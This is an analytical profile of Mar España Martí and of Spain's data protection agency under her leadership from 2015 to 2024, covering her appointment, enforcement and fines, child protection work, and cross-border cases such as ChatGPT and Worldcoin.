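# Mar España Martí: her career before and during her leadership of Spain's data protection agency

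## Education, earlier public posts and appointment in 2015

María del Mar España Martí is a Spanish lawyer and career civil servant who directed the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), Spain's data protection regulator. The AEPD enforces the law on how companies and public bodies may collect, keep and use information about identifiable people. She was appointed on 24 July 2015, and the cabinet ended her appointment on 23 December 2024 through *Real Decreto 1323/2024, de 23 de diciembre* (2024), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), Spain's official gazette.

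The agency goes back to a 1992 law on the computer processing of personal data. According to the preamble of *Real Decreto 389/2021, de 1 de junio* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021), the new body's defining feature was its director's absolute independence. A press note from the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Función Pública (2021) describes today's AEPD as a nationwide independent administrative authority with its own legal personality.

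For almost six of España's years in charge, the agency worked under an older statute, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 428/1993, de 26 de marzo* (1993). It required the agency to inform people of their rights, decide their complaints and comment on draft laws that affected personal data. Inspectors could enter premises, examine the machines and demand a program's documentation to work out its algorithm. The director could penalise private holders of data, but in cases involving public administrations could only press for disciplinary proceedings. The director's acts counted as the agency's own, and anyone who disagreed with them had to go to court. Because the director held so much power, it mattered a good deal who made the appointment and from which candidates.

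### Education and the senior civil service

Much of the information about España's earlier career comes from a one-page CV of 5 November 2015, *María del Mar España Martí* (2015). It lists a law degree from ICADE, part of the Universidad Pontificia Comillas, a master's in the international protection of human rights from the Universidad de Alcalá, near Madrid, and a shorter postgraduate qualification in managing non-profit bodies from the Luis Vives Foundation. It doesn't give the years of these qualifications. Although she trained as a lawyer, all the jobs it lists are public posts.

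In 1989 she joined the Cuerpo Superior de Administradores Civiles del Estado, the corps of senior generalists who staff the upper levels of Spain's central administration. Candidates still enter by competitive examination, either from outside or by promotion from lower grades (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). Members are permanent officials, so a minister can remove them from a post, but they stay in the corps and can move to another ministry, a region or an independent institution. España's career followed that pattern for a quarter of a century.

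### From Cantabria to the Ombudsman

Her first known post was probably as a technical adviser in the education inspectorate of Cantabria, a region on Spain's north coast. The job does not appear in the CV, but *New Director of Spain's Data Protection Authority announces her strategy*, a trade report from Privacy Laws & Business, mentions it without dates. It comes last in a list that otherwise runs backwards in time, which suggests she held it sometime between 1989 and 1994.

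From 1994 she was secretary general of the Instituto de la Mujer (Women's Institute), which promotes social equality between the sexes and women's full participation in public life. The Institute studies the position of women, advises the government, and receives complaints of sex discrimination and passes them on through administrative channels. Under the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 774/1997, de 30 de mayo* (1997), it was an autonomous body within the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. The minister chaired its governing council, and the cabinet appointed and removed its director general. Her CV calls it "an independent public body", which overstates its independence.

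As secretary general, España headed the office that handled staff and training, the budget and accounts, the computer system, working methods, and technical and legal support. The office also ran a documentation centre on women. The secretary general served as secretary to the governing council, with a voice but no vote. These duties were set out in a reorganisation that took effect in June 1997, three months before she left, so they may not exactly match those of her earlier years.

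The labour minister, Javier Arenas, ended her appointment with effect from 15 September 1997, on the proposal of the Institute's director general and with thanks for her services. His order, printed in the Boletín Oficial del Estado of 30 September, also confirms her corps and her rank, deputy director general. She had arrived under a Socialist government and stayed for more than a year after the conservative Partido Popular took power in 1996, which suggests that both governments treated the post as a career official's job rather than a political one.

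The CV then has a gap until 1999, when she went to Andalusia as the education ministry's "Representative for Supervision". The trade report lists her as director of the "Andalusian Education Supervisory Authority". Both titles are probably translations of *Alta Inspección*, the service through which the central government checks that the regions, which run the schools, follow national education law. If so, she worked for the central government, not the Andalusian one.

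Her next post was on the board of the region's public broadcaster, Radio y Televisión de Andalucía (RTVA). The broadcaster's own report for 2001 to 2003, RTVA (2004), shows that she took her seat on 12 July 2000 and resigned on 4 June 2002. Her CV also lists her as a board member from 2000 to 2002, but the trade report describes her as an "advisor" to Canal Sur, the broadcaster's main channel, probably because the Spanish word *consejera* can mean either "board member" or "advisor".

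This was a more political appointment than the earlier ones. The parliamentary groups proposed candidates, and the Andalusian parliament elected the fifteen board members by a two-thirds majority. By law, the members were to be people of professional merit, with a political balance among them. RTVA's list of members has no party labels, so it does not show which group proposed España. The company had about 1,500 employees and a budget of more than 200 million euros by the end of 2003. The board reviewed the programme schedules and the company's compliance with advertising rules. It also approved agreements with other public bodies, including one with the Ministry of Economy in March 2001 to explain the introduction of the euro to viewers. After España resigned, her seat stayed empty for six months.

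She left for the office of the Defensor del Pueblo, Spain's national Ombudsman, where she was secretary general from 2002 to 2010. This was her longest post before the AEPD and the most similar to her work there. The Ombudsman is parliament's commissioner for protecting rights outside the courts. The office supervises public administrations and can also go to the Constitutional Court, either on behalf of an individual or to challenge a law (Defensor del Pueblo, 2015). Much like a data protection authority, it takes complaints from the public against far more powerful bodies and has to keep its distance from the government of the day.

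In October 2002 the national Ombudsman and its regional counterparts met in Pamplona. The proceedings, Defensor del Pueblo de Navarra's *XVII Jornadas de Coordinación de Defensores del Pueblo* (2002), include a paper of about eighteen pages by España, whose title translates as "The contribution of immigrants to social welfare". It is one of ten papers on migration and social services. Most of the others, to judge by their titles, deal with what immigrants need from the state, such as housing, schooling and access to services. The Ombudsman, Enrique Múgica, argued in his opening speech that the meeting should also look at what migrant workers contribute to the economy and the system of social protection, which is the subject of España's paper. Múgica also told the audience that anyone short of copies of the office's new study on juvenile criminal law could probably get them from her.

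During the same period, she taught on the Alcalá human rights master's from 2004 to 2010 and on a master's in political action at the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid from 2004 to 2009.

It is unclear what she did between 2010 and January 2012. Her CV lists nothing for that period, and no other record of a post has been found. Little can be concluded from the gap, because a member of the corps might leave an ordinary ministry job out of a one-page CV, and hers also omits her time in Cantabria.

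### Castilla-La Mancha, 2012 to 2015

In January 2012 España became deputy minister for the presidency and public administration in Castilla-La Mancha, the region south and east of Madrid. *Castilla-La Mancha*, Díaz Revorio's review of the region's politics in 2012, describes a reshuffle the same month in which the head of the department, Jesús Labrador, left to become the central government's delegate in the region and Leandro Esteban replaced him. The regional president was María Dolores de Cospedal, who was also secretary general of the Partido Popular, which by then also governed nationally.

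A decree in the regional gazette (Junta de Comunidades de Castilla-La Mancha, 2011) made the department responsible for the secretariat of the regional cabinet and for helping the president coordinate the other departments. España was deputy secretary of that cabinet and coordinated the government's legislative work. (The English CV uses "Council of Ministers", which normally means the national cabinet.) The region passed eleven laws in 2012, two of them budgets, and Díaz Revorio puts the cumulative cut in its budget since 2010 at close to 23 percent. The region had already abolished some of its institutions, including the office of ombudsman in 2011. The ombudsman had given a paper at the Pamplona meeting where España also gave one.

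She also chaired two commissions, one coordinating the local police forces and the other dealing with electronic administration and simplifying procedures. The second included a Committee for the Security of Information, whose task was to promote data protection policies within the regional administration. She was also responsible for transparency, good governance and modernising public services.

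That committee is the only data protection work listed in her CV before she became head of the AEPD. The experience was relevant because she had seen how a public administration handles citizens' data, but she gained it as an administrator with several other duties. She came to the AEPD mainly with many years of experience managing public bodies, including eight years at an institution that defends rights.

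### How she became director

Under article 14 of the agency's 1993 statute, the government appointed the director by royal decree for a four-year term. The minister of justice proposed the candidate from among the members of the Consejo Consultivo (Advisory Council), a body of outsiders that advised the director. The first director, Juan José Martín-Casallo, was appointed from the Council in October 1993 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1993).

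In practice, this hardly narrowed the government's choice. Parliament, local government, universities and others put forward most of the Council's handful of members, but the minister of justice proposed the central administration's member. The statute required expertise in the field only of the universities' member. A minister with a candidate in mind could therefore put that person on the Council first and then propose them as director.

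This is what happened in July 2015. España had left Castilla-La Mancha in June. On 3 July the national cabinet, on the proposal of the justice minister, Rafael Catalá, named a new Council of ten. The members appear in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden JUS/1327/2015, de 3 de julio* (2015):

| Seat or proposing body | Member |
|---|---|
| Congress of Deputies | Meritxell Batet Lamaña |
| Senate | María Rosa Vindel López |
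| Central state administration (minister of justice) | María del Mar España Martí |
| Catalan data protection authority | Maria Àngels Barbarà i Fondevila, its director |
| Basque government | José Ignacio Pariente de Prada, director of the Basque data protection agency |
| Federation of municipalities and provinces | Ángel Fernández Díaz |
| Royal Academy of History | Luis Antonio Ribot García |
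| Council of Universities | Julián Valero Torrijos |
| Council of Consumers and Users | Alejandro Perales Albert |
| Chamber of Commerce | Pablo Poza Cisneros |

Three weeks later, on 24 July, the cabinet approved two decrees. *Real Decreto 713/2015, de 24 de julio* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2015) ended the directorship of José Luis Rodríguez Álvarez. Its legal basis was the two articles covering the four-year term and a director's departure at the end of that term or at the director's own request, so he was not dismissed for misconduct. He probably left because his term had expired, as the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, reported that he had served four years and was returning to the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. *Real Decreto 715/2015, de 24 de julio* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2015) named España in his place. Catalá presented her to the press on 27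 July, and she set out her plans for the agency there.

In law, the government alone chose España. The decree of appointment records only a proposal from the minister and a deliberation in the cabinet, which matches the statute. Privacy Laws & Business reports that the Ministry of Justice proposed her, the Advisory Council then elected her, and Congress ratified the decision, but the statute provided for neither of the last two steps. It gave the Council no vote on the choice of director, and the other members had a right to a hearing only if the government wanted to remove a director early. Congress's only role was to propose one member of the Council, in this case Batet. The Council or a parliamentary committee may have met España or expressed a view, but the appointment did not depend on it.

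The obvious objection to this choice is that the AEPD supervises public administrations as well as companies, yet Catalá, a Partido Popular minister, had given it a director who until the month before held a senior post in a Partido Popular regional government. He could have proposed other members of the Council, who included the heads of two working data protection authorities and an academic whose seat required expertise in the field.

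Her record offered some evidence that she could act independently of the government. She had been a career official since 1989, had worked under governments of both main parties, and had spent eight years at an institution that answers to parliament. The statute also protected her independence by barring the director from taking instructions from anyone. The government could end the term early only for a serious breach of duty, incapacity, incompatibility or a conviction for an intentional crime, and only after formal proceedings.

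Those protections are real, but they apply only once the director is in office. The objection to how the director is chosen therefore holds, though it is a criticism of the 1993 rule more than of España, since any government could have used the state's seat in the same way. Parliament replaced the rule in 2018, while she was still in the post.

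## The agency's work in Spain under her direction

España set out her programme on 27 July 2015. Privacy Laws & Business reported that she thought those who dealt with the AEPD too often saw it only as a body that issues penalties. She wanted the agency to work with companies, public bodies and individuals, to encourage innovation that respects privacy, and to balance privacy against the demand for transparency. She also wanted Spanish organisations to take the initiative on data protection before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, began to apply. The EU did not adopt the regulation until April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018.

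The programme is a reasonable standard for judging the next nine years, but EU and Spanish law caused much of the change at the agency, and that change would have happened under any director.

### New powers and a new statute

Earlier European law listed organisations' duties and let regulators react when someone broke them. According to the preamble of BOE's *Real Decreto 389/2021* (2021), which contains the agency's current statute, the GDPR replaced that model with one based on risk. An organisation must first assess how its use of data could harm people's rights, then choose measures to reduce that risk. It may have to design privacy into a product from the start, carry out a formal impact assessment, or appoint a data protection officer, who advises the organisation and monitors its use of data.

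The preventive approach that España announced in 2015 was largely the one the EU was about to impose, so she deserves more credit for starting early than for the idea.

The GDPR also gave national authorities stronger powers to investigate, order corrections and punish. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Parliament adapted Spanish law to the regulation in December 2018 with Organic Law 3/2018 (the 2018 data protection law). The law gave the AEPD its present legal status, changed the rules on its budget and staffing, and allowed it to run audit plans and issue circulars. When the agency fines a company more than a million euros, it must now publish the company's name, the infringement and the amount in the BOE. The AEPD's *Resolución de 17 de julio de 2023* (2023) is one such notice.

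Public bodies still do not pay fines. As AEPD's *Memoria anual 2023* explains, the agency can only declare that they have broken the law. It did so 58 times in 2023 and 37 in 2024. In 2023 it sanctioned the health department of Castilla-La Mancha, which had not shown that it had carried out measures the agency ordered. España had once worked for that regional government, but she had left eight years earlier, so the case is only weak evidence of her independence.

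A more sensitive case ended without a penalty. In March 2014 the newspaper *La Razón* published the names, postings and photographs of 33 judges who had signed a manifesto, under a headline about a conspiracy of "sovereigntist" judges. Twenty-four judges serving in Catalonia complained about the newspaper and the Interior Ministry. According to the AEPD's *Memoria anual 2024*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the investigation stage, and the agency then closed it because the time limit for penalties had passed.

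The new statute came in June 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect. It bans all staff from taking instructions, a protection the director already had. The agency's circulars, which set out how it will apply the law, became binding once published in the BOE. Ministerio de Política Territorial y Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el Real Decreto* (2021) adds that the public and the Council of State, the government's advisory body, must be consulted on them first. The statute also created a division for technological innovation and replaced the director with a president, who has a deputy. España still signed the 2023 annual report as director because no president had yet taken over.

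### Guides, tools and mediation

Her first strategic plan covered 2015 to 2019. The AEPD argued in its *Memoria 2015* that protecting people's data would increasingly depend on prevention and on organisations acting before they had to. A year into the job, in *Plan Estratégico 2015-2019. Estado de ejecución*, España Martí (2016) grouped the work under five headings, none of which mentions penalties: prevention; innovation; cooperation and transparency; closeness to the people who handle data professionally; and efficiency.

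In *Iniciativas y cifras más destacadas del Plan Estratégico 2015-2019*, the AEPD reports that it produced 76 guides and tools and held more than 200 public events on the GDPR for public administrations. Its online tool Facilita_RGPD gives small businesses the minimum documents they need to comply. By the agency's count, more than 800,000 small firms and self-employed people had visited the tool, and more than 200,000 businesses had obtained the documents. The agency also opened a channel for GDPR questions in March 2018, two months before the regulation began to apply, and received 5,500 questions from organisations and privacy professionals.

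The agency also tried mediation. From January 2018 it mediated 267 disputes between customers and telecoms companies and settled 74 percent of them in the customer's favour. That is a good rate, but 267 is a small number compared with the more than 47,000 complaints the agency received over the period of the plan.

The number of data protection officers registered with the agency rose from almost 50,000 at the end of the plan to more than 111,000 in 2023. Most of that growth is probably due to the GDPR, which obliges many organisations to appoint an officer. The agency supported the officers with a certification scheme and a channel for their questions, which received 850 queries in 2023 and 724 in 2024.

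On this evidence, España did what she had promised, since the agency advised far more people than it punished. It is harder to tell whether the advice worked. The figures cover visits, downloads and documents, but a firm can download a privacy policy without following it. The later rise in complaints is also inconclusive, because people who know their rights better complain more.

### The priority channel

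The agency's most original measure under her direction was probably the priority channel (*Canal prioritario*), which it created under the first strategic plan. Anyone can use it to request the urgent removal of sexual or violent photographs, videos or recordings posted online without consent. Young people aged 14 to 18 have a separate way to submit requests.

The agency first checks whether a request is urgent. If it is, the agency orders the website or service to take the material down as an interim measure and checks that it complies. It can also move an ordinary complaint onto the urgent route. Punishing the person who posted the material is a separate, slower process because the agency has to prove who it was. In its 2024 report, the agency describes a case about social media videos that showed the complainant affected by alcohol. The sites that hosted the videos had closed, but the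 agency dropped both proceedings because none of the internet addresses it obtained matched the day of the upload.

The agency reported 25 urgent interventions for 2021 (AEPD, 2022), 51 for 2022 (AEPD, *Memoria 2022*) and 62 for 2024 (AEPD, 2025). It said the 2024 figure was a 70 percent increase, which implies about 36 in 2023. These numbers are small for a service whose potential beneficiaries, by the agency's estimate, included eight million young people. Many more people apply than get an urgent intervention. In 2023, requests rose by 36 percent, but the number the agency treated as urgent fell by 32 percent.

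Websites obeyed 94 percent of the 2023 removal orders by the end of that year and the rest in the first days of 2024. The rate fell to 82 percent in 2024, which the agency attributed to the difficulty of enforcing the law on a global internet, especially against providers outside Spain. The channel is still a good example of what España had in mind in 2015, because a quick removal may matter more to the person in the picture than a fine two years later.

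### Children, age verification and addictive design

España created a unit for minors in her first year. In 2019 the agency added a working group of outside experts on children, digital health and privacy. The agency also ran publicity campaigns, including one with UNICEF España on what parents should consider before giving a child a phone. The accompanying guide had more than 350,000 downloads by the end of 2023.

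In 2023 the agency asked education authorities to consider restricting electronic devices in schools. Some of its evidence was thin. In its annual report for that year, it wrote that intelligence scores had fallen by 2.5 to 4.3 points a decade since the millennium, citing only "recent studies". The connection between phones in classrooms and data protection is also open to question. The agency argued that protecting children's data and privacy means protecting their development. This is true up to a point, but it would justify a regulator's interest in almost anything a child does online.

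The usual objection to age checks on pornography sites is that adults would have to identify themselves to the site or an intermediary. On 14 December 2023 the agency presented ten principles for avoiding this, along with prototypes it had tested on the main operating systems. The user's own device handles the proof of age, so neither the website nor a "trusted third party" learns who the person is or how old they are.

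The proposal won two prizes in 2024 at the Global Privacy Assembly, an international gathering of data protection authorities. It was still only a design, which parents could not yet use. That year, the Ministry for Digital Transformation set up a working group, which included the agency, to help develop a tool modelled on the EU's planned digital identity wallet.

In January 2024 the agency combined its work on children in a strategy of 35 measures, which covered cooperation with other regulators, children's rights, and investigations and penalties. The same year it presented two reports on addictive patterns, which are features of an app or website that keep people using it for longer than they intended. According to Iberian Lawyer's summary, the reports found that platforms, apps and services include such patterns in their processing of users' data to increase engagement. The agency argued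 that long exposure could harm physical and mental health, and that children were especially vulnerable.

A platform that uses information about a child to keep that child watching is processing personal data, so the GDPR applies. The agency said it published the reports to raise awareness.

### Complaints and fines

The law also changed how the agency deals with complaints. Officials first check whether a complaint contains enough evidence of an infringement. The 2018 law then lets them forward it to the organisation concerned, which may be able to put things right. They normally investigate and consider a penalty only if that fails. In 2023 almost 70 percent of complaints ended at the first check. Of the rest, 86 percent ended after the agency forwarded them and only 8 percent ended in penalty proceedings, which the agency called exceptional. Fewer than 2 percent of the cases it closed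 that year ended in a fine.

The forwarding step fits España's wish for an agency that does more than punish. But parliament created it, and the volume of complaints would have made something like it necessary anyway. The agency received almost 14,000 complaints in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2023.

The law firm Linklaters gives the exact total value of fines for 2023 and 2024 in *The Spanish data watchdog ramps up enforcement*. The Vienna-based privacy campaign group noyb gives a rounded total for 2022 in *España*, a short assessment from 2023. The other figures come from the agency, except the averages, which are calculated from the totals.

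| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 15,128 | 21,590 | 18,855 |
| Complaints pending at year end | 3,707 | 4,906 | 5,629 |
| Fines | 385 (noyb: 378) | 367 | 281 |
| Total value of fines | about €20 million | €29.8 million | €35.6 million |
| Average fine | just over €50,000 | about €81,000 | about €127,000 |
| Largest fine | Google, €10 million | CaixaBank, €5 million | Energya VM, €5 million |

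The agency fined the bank CaixaBank for failing to keep personal data secure and to build data protection into its systems, and ordered it to fix the problem. It fined the energy company Energya VM under the GDPR's rules on using data lawfully, fairly and transparently and on demonstrating compliance. The insurer Generali received the second-largest fine of 2024, 4 million euros, after a security breach in which the agency found poor security, poor design and a violation of the rules on impact assessments. Cases involving data breaches accounted for about 40 percent of the value of all fines in 2023 and 2024.

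The agency had earlier fined the bank BBVA 5 million euros after five complaints in 2019 about a document that combined a customer's declaration of economic activity with the bank's privacy policy. The Audiencia Nacional, the court that reviews the agency's decisions, annulled the fine in February 2023. According to the law firm ECIJA (2024), which calls it the agency's first big GDPR fine, the Supreme Court then restored it. The judges held that the agency may examine a company's whole privacy policy based on individual complaints, provided the infringements are connected and the company can defend itself. This ruling matters more than the fine to a regulator that wants to correct a company's general practices rather than single incidents.

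The agency also imposed very small fines, including for video surveillance, which accounted for 164 of the 492 penalty proceedings it completed in 2023. Its 2024 report describes a fine of 2,400 euros for continuously filming the tables in a dining room, and two of 500 euros each for the political party Vox, whose cameras recorded too much of the street and whose signs lacked the required information. The agency explained that video surveillance cases are usually less serious and often involve private individuals, so a large fine would be disproportionate.

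Between 2022 and 2024 the agency imposed fewer but larger fines. Linklaters reads this as a deliberate shift towards complex, high-impact cases, and the agency itself pointed to greater complexity. A staff shortage may also explain some of the fall in the number of fines. According to the agency's 2023 report, managers had moved staff to the first check of complaints to cope with a surge in new ones, which left the teams that run penalty proceedings short of people.

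The agency was short of staff. By the end of 2023 the inspection department had twice as many staff as in 2007 but seven times as many complaints. It grew only from 103 to 106 people in 2024, because Spain passed no state budget that year and the agency could not create the posts it had planned. Parliament had also given the agency extra duties under laws on telecoms, police data, child protection and sexual freedom.

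Part of España's response was a new online form that asks people a series of questions before they complain, and tells them whether the agency can help and what evidence they need. Complaints about advertising fell from 20 percent of the total in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024, and the agency attributed much of the drop to the form, but the number of pending complaints kept rising.

### Too timid, or too ready to fine?

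noyb called the agency's penalties timid, comparing the 20 million euros it imposed in 2022 with the 214 million the French authority imposed in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the years differ and a single case can greatly change a total. The Google fine alone made up about half of Spain's 2022 figure. Over the next two years, the Spanish total rose by more than three quarters, but it was still only a sixth of the French figure for 2021.

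noyb was more positive about the agency's output. In 2022 the AEPD had a budget of 16.9 million euros and about 185 staff, almost the same resources as its Irish counterpart, yet noyb estimated that it issued as many decisions in a day as the Irish authority did in a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the agency's output, because more than half of its decisions in 2022 were refusals at the first check. noyb also praised the agency for publishing its decisions online, where anyone can see how it interprets the law. The 2018 law requires some of this publication, at least for the largest fines on companies.

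Its most practical criticism concerned access. To complain online, a person needs a digital certificate or another official electronic identity, while some other authorities accept an email. The alternatives are to write by post or go to a registry office. That is a real obstacle for people living abroad or uncomfortable with technology, and it sits badly with España's promise of an agency that engages with individuals. The agency's account of the new complaint form mentions clearer questions and better evidence, but no change to the identity requirement. (noyb also objected to the agency's handling of online tracking by foreign technology companies, and to the way the political parties went about choosing España's successor.)

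Spain has long led Europe in the number of data protection fines. ISMS Forum (2025), a Spanish association of information security professionals, counted 1,191 Spanish penalties between the start of the GDPR and 31 January 2025, almost all of them from España's time. In June 2026 her successor, Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, said that some might boast of this record but that he saw it as a reason to reflect. According to ElHuffPost's *España es el país de la UE que más sanciona* (2026), he was open to a new strategy that would stop "killing flies with cannon fire", and pointed out that the agency's resources had not grown while its regulatory challenges had.

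noyb and Cotino can both be right, since an agency that fines hundreds of people and small businesses a year can lead Europe in the number of fines and still take little money from large companies. España's last two years had already moved away from that pattern, with fewer fines and a much higher average. The number then rose again under Cotino, to 325 in 2025, according to the consultancy BDO. That year's largest fine, just over 10 million euros for the airport operator AENA, also falls outside her record. ISMS Forum's *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026), which covers 2025, still puts Spain first in Europe by number of penalties but only sixth by their total value.

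## International roles and cross-border cases, including ChatGPT

The AEPD's director also has international duties, because Europe's national authorities have to apply EU data protection law together. España held Spain's seat in the European body that coordinates them, and her agency ran the secretariat of a similar network with Latin America. She held both roles because she was director and was not elected to either.

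### Seats that came with the directorship

When España took over in July 2015, each EU country's data protection authority was represented on the Article 29 Working Party, which could only give advice. On 25 May 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it, with the power to make decisions that bind national authorities. The heads of those authorities are members of the Board, so she held Spain's seat until her appointment ended in December 2024. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own authorities, but the AEPD represents them on the Board under Spain's 2018 data protection law.

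The Board's members elect only a chair and two deputy chairs. In 2024, they elected Zdravko Vukić, the head of the Croatian authority, as a deputy chair (EDPB, 2025). There is no sign that España ever held either post. It is also hard to tell how much of the Board's work she did in person, because attendance lists such as the one in EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023) name authorities rather than people.

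The other body is the Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos (Ibero-American Data Protection Network), which brings together authorities from Spain, Portugal and Latin America. The AEPD holds its permanent secretariat, as the agency's *Memoria Anual 2025* confirms. The agency keeps this role whoever its director is. The role gives it steady influence on the network's work but no authority over the other members.

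España inherited the agency's work with other European authorities and with the Ibero-American Data Protection Network. AEPD (2015) lists a plenary of the European authorities and the network's thirteenth meeting among the agency's activities just before she arrived. The network's main product in her years was a set of common data protection standards, adopted in 2017, which countries in the region can use when they write their own laws. The agency was helping to update the standards in 2025.

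Around the network's twentieth anniversary, the agency also contributed to a declaration on neurodata (information about a person's brain activity). A legal committee of the Organization of American States approved the declaration, according to the AEPD. Such declarations can shape later laws but are not legally binding.

### Who leads a cross-border case

The GDPR lets a company that operates in several EU countries deal mainly with one regulator. The authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads the case. Many large American technology companies have that establishment in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the cases that people in Spain care about most.

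If someone in Spain complains about one of these companies, the AEPD sends the complaint to the lead authority. The AEPD remains an "authority concerned", so it keeps the complainant informed and has a say in the result. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object to it. If the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute.

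On 13 April 2023, the European Data Protection Board adopted a binding decision in a case about Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States. The authorities had disagreed over whether the Irish decision had to include a fine, an order to comply, or both (EDPB, 2023). Twenty-seven EU members voted for the Board's decision and one abstained. The next month, the Irish authority fined Meta 1.2 billion euros.

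Spain therefore has a real say in these decisions but cannot control how long they take. According to the agency's 2025 report, cross-border cases are far fewer than local ones but take more time and work because all the authorities have to reach a consensus. Spain also leads some cases. In one, the agency fined the sports retailer Sprinter 2.6 million euros in 2025 over a data breach that affected about four million people in Spain and others elsewhere in the EU.

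According to noyb, the AEPD closed a Spanish citizen's complaint about online tracking because the company responsible was based in Ireland, so the agency considered the Irish authority competent. The Irish authority, however, refuses to handle such complaints from people who live outside Ireland, so neither authority examined this one. Noyb links the case to its complaints about Apple's tracking code.

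The case fell under the e-Privacy rules rather than the GDPR. These rules come from a separate, older EU directive on matters such as storing or reading information on a user's phone. Each country enforces its own version, and the directive has no lead-authority system like the GDPR's. On noyb's account, the agency's decision is therefore hard to defend, because it sent the complainant to an authority that had no duty under the GDPR to take the case. But noyb campaigns on this issue and gives the agency's reasoning in a single sentence. The agency may have had a further argument, for example about whether the Spanish version of the rules applied to a company established in Ireland.

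### ChatGPT

When ChatGPT became popular, its developer OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so there was no lead authority and any national regulator could investigate. Italy acted first. In March 2023, its authority temporarily restricted the chatbot after a breach involving users' conversations (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023, *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*).

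España's agency first sought a common European response, asking the EDPB in early April to put ChatGPT on the agenda of its next plenary. A spokesperson said the aim was "harmonised actions" under the GDPR, according to IAPP's *AEPD urges EDPB probe into ChatGPT*.

The plenary took place online on 13 April. The same day, the agency announced that it had opened a preliminary investigation of OpenAI on its own initiative, for a possible breach of the law. At this stage, officials gather facts and decide whether they justify penalty proceedings. The agency did not accuse OpenAI of any particular infringement in the announcement.

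Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the agency as supporting the development of technologies such as AI, but only with full respect for the law. The agency also argued that a service used worldwide that could greatly affect people's rights called for coordinated action across Europe. It would run its own investigation in parallel with that work.

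The Board decided to set up a task force for the authorities to exchange information and cooperate on possible enforcement. It also agreed to have one of its expert groups work on generative AI more broadly. Spain's request probably helped bring this about, but España does not deserve sole credit for the task force. The EDPB minutes list the item as an update from the Italian authority, with no mention of the Spanish request.

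On 8 May 2023 the Red Iberoamericana, the agency's other network, announced coordinated action on ChatGPT. DataGuidance's *International* (2023) lists its concerns, including the legal basis for using personal data, transfers to third parties, weak age checks and security. The network planned to monitor the service and advised people to read the privacy policy before giving it personal information.

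The European task force took more than a year to publish its first, preliminary findings, which appeared on 24 May 2024 in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The task force had no power to fine OpenAI or order changes. Its sharpest criticism concerned accuracy, since the GDPR requires personal data to be correct and a chatbot can invent facts about real people. It concluded that OpenAI's warnings to users were helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

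The task force also wanted companies to tell users explicitly that generated text may be biased or made up. People must also have an easy way to exercise their rights. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* notes that when OpenAI could not correct a false statement about someone for technical reasons, it suggested that the person ask for erasure instead. Erasure may stop the chatbot from repeating the statement, but the GDPR also gives people a right to correction.

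OpenAI acquired an Irish establishment in February 2024, and The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains that the Irish authority was expected to take the lead from then on. Spain could in principle still examine what OpenAI had done earlier, but it now had much less room to act alone.

The Spanish investigation has no known result. Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices* lists it as "under deliberation" and records only its opening in April 2023. The agency may have closed the file or passed material to Ireland without saying so publicly. When España left office, twenty months after the agency announced the investigation, it had not published a decision on OpenAI. Her agency helped to put ChatGPT on the European agenda, but there is no evidence that its investigation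 changed anything at the company.

### Worldcoin

The agency acted much faster against Worldcoin, even though this case had a lead authority. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scanned people's irises and gave them cryptocurrency in return. The scans were meant to give people a digital identity that could prove they were human as AI became more common. A device called the Orb photographed each person's irises, eyes and face and turned the images into a biometric pattern.

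Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, scanned people in shopping centres in Madrid and other Spanish cities. The reward was about 88 tokens, worth some 556 euros at the price given in El Cronista's *El Gobierno nacional prohíbe a Worldcoin pagar cientos de euros* (2024).

On 20 February 2024 the agency confirmed that it was investigating four complaints. On 6 March España told a press conference in Madrid that it had ordered Tools for Humanity to stop. She signed the order, the AEPD's *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional*, which required the company to stop collecting and processing the scans in Spain immediately, block the data it already had, and confirm within 72 hours that it had done so.

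Complaints cited in the order said that the company was scanning minors and that it was not clear to users that they were handing over biometric data. Some complainants said they could not get a copy of their consent form. Those who wanted to withdraw their consent were told to delete the app, which is not the same as deleting the data. One complainant had tried an online deletion form, but the code needed to complete the request always arrived after it had expired.

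The agency therefore concluded provisionally that consent, which must be informed and free, was probably neither, because people did not know enough about the scan and could not change their minds afterwards. The company had also not shown that it needed biometric data, or that no less intrusive method would work.

Tools for Humanity had its European establishment in Bavaria, so the Bavarian authority was the lead authority. España's agency relied on article 66 of the GDPR, an exception for urgent cases. It lets an authority other than the lead take provisional measures to protect people's rights, but only in its own country and for no more than three months. The authority must also inform the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the European Commission.

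The agency justified the urgency by citing the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, the presence of minors and the "great social alarm" visible in newspapers and on television. News coverage is a poor reason to bypass another regulator, since it reflects public concern rather than harm. The other grounds are stronger, because people can't replace their irises as they would a stolen password, and each week of waiting would have meant more scans.

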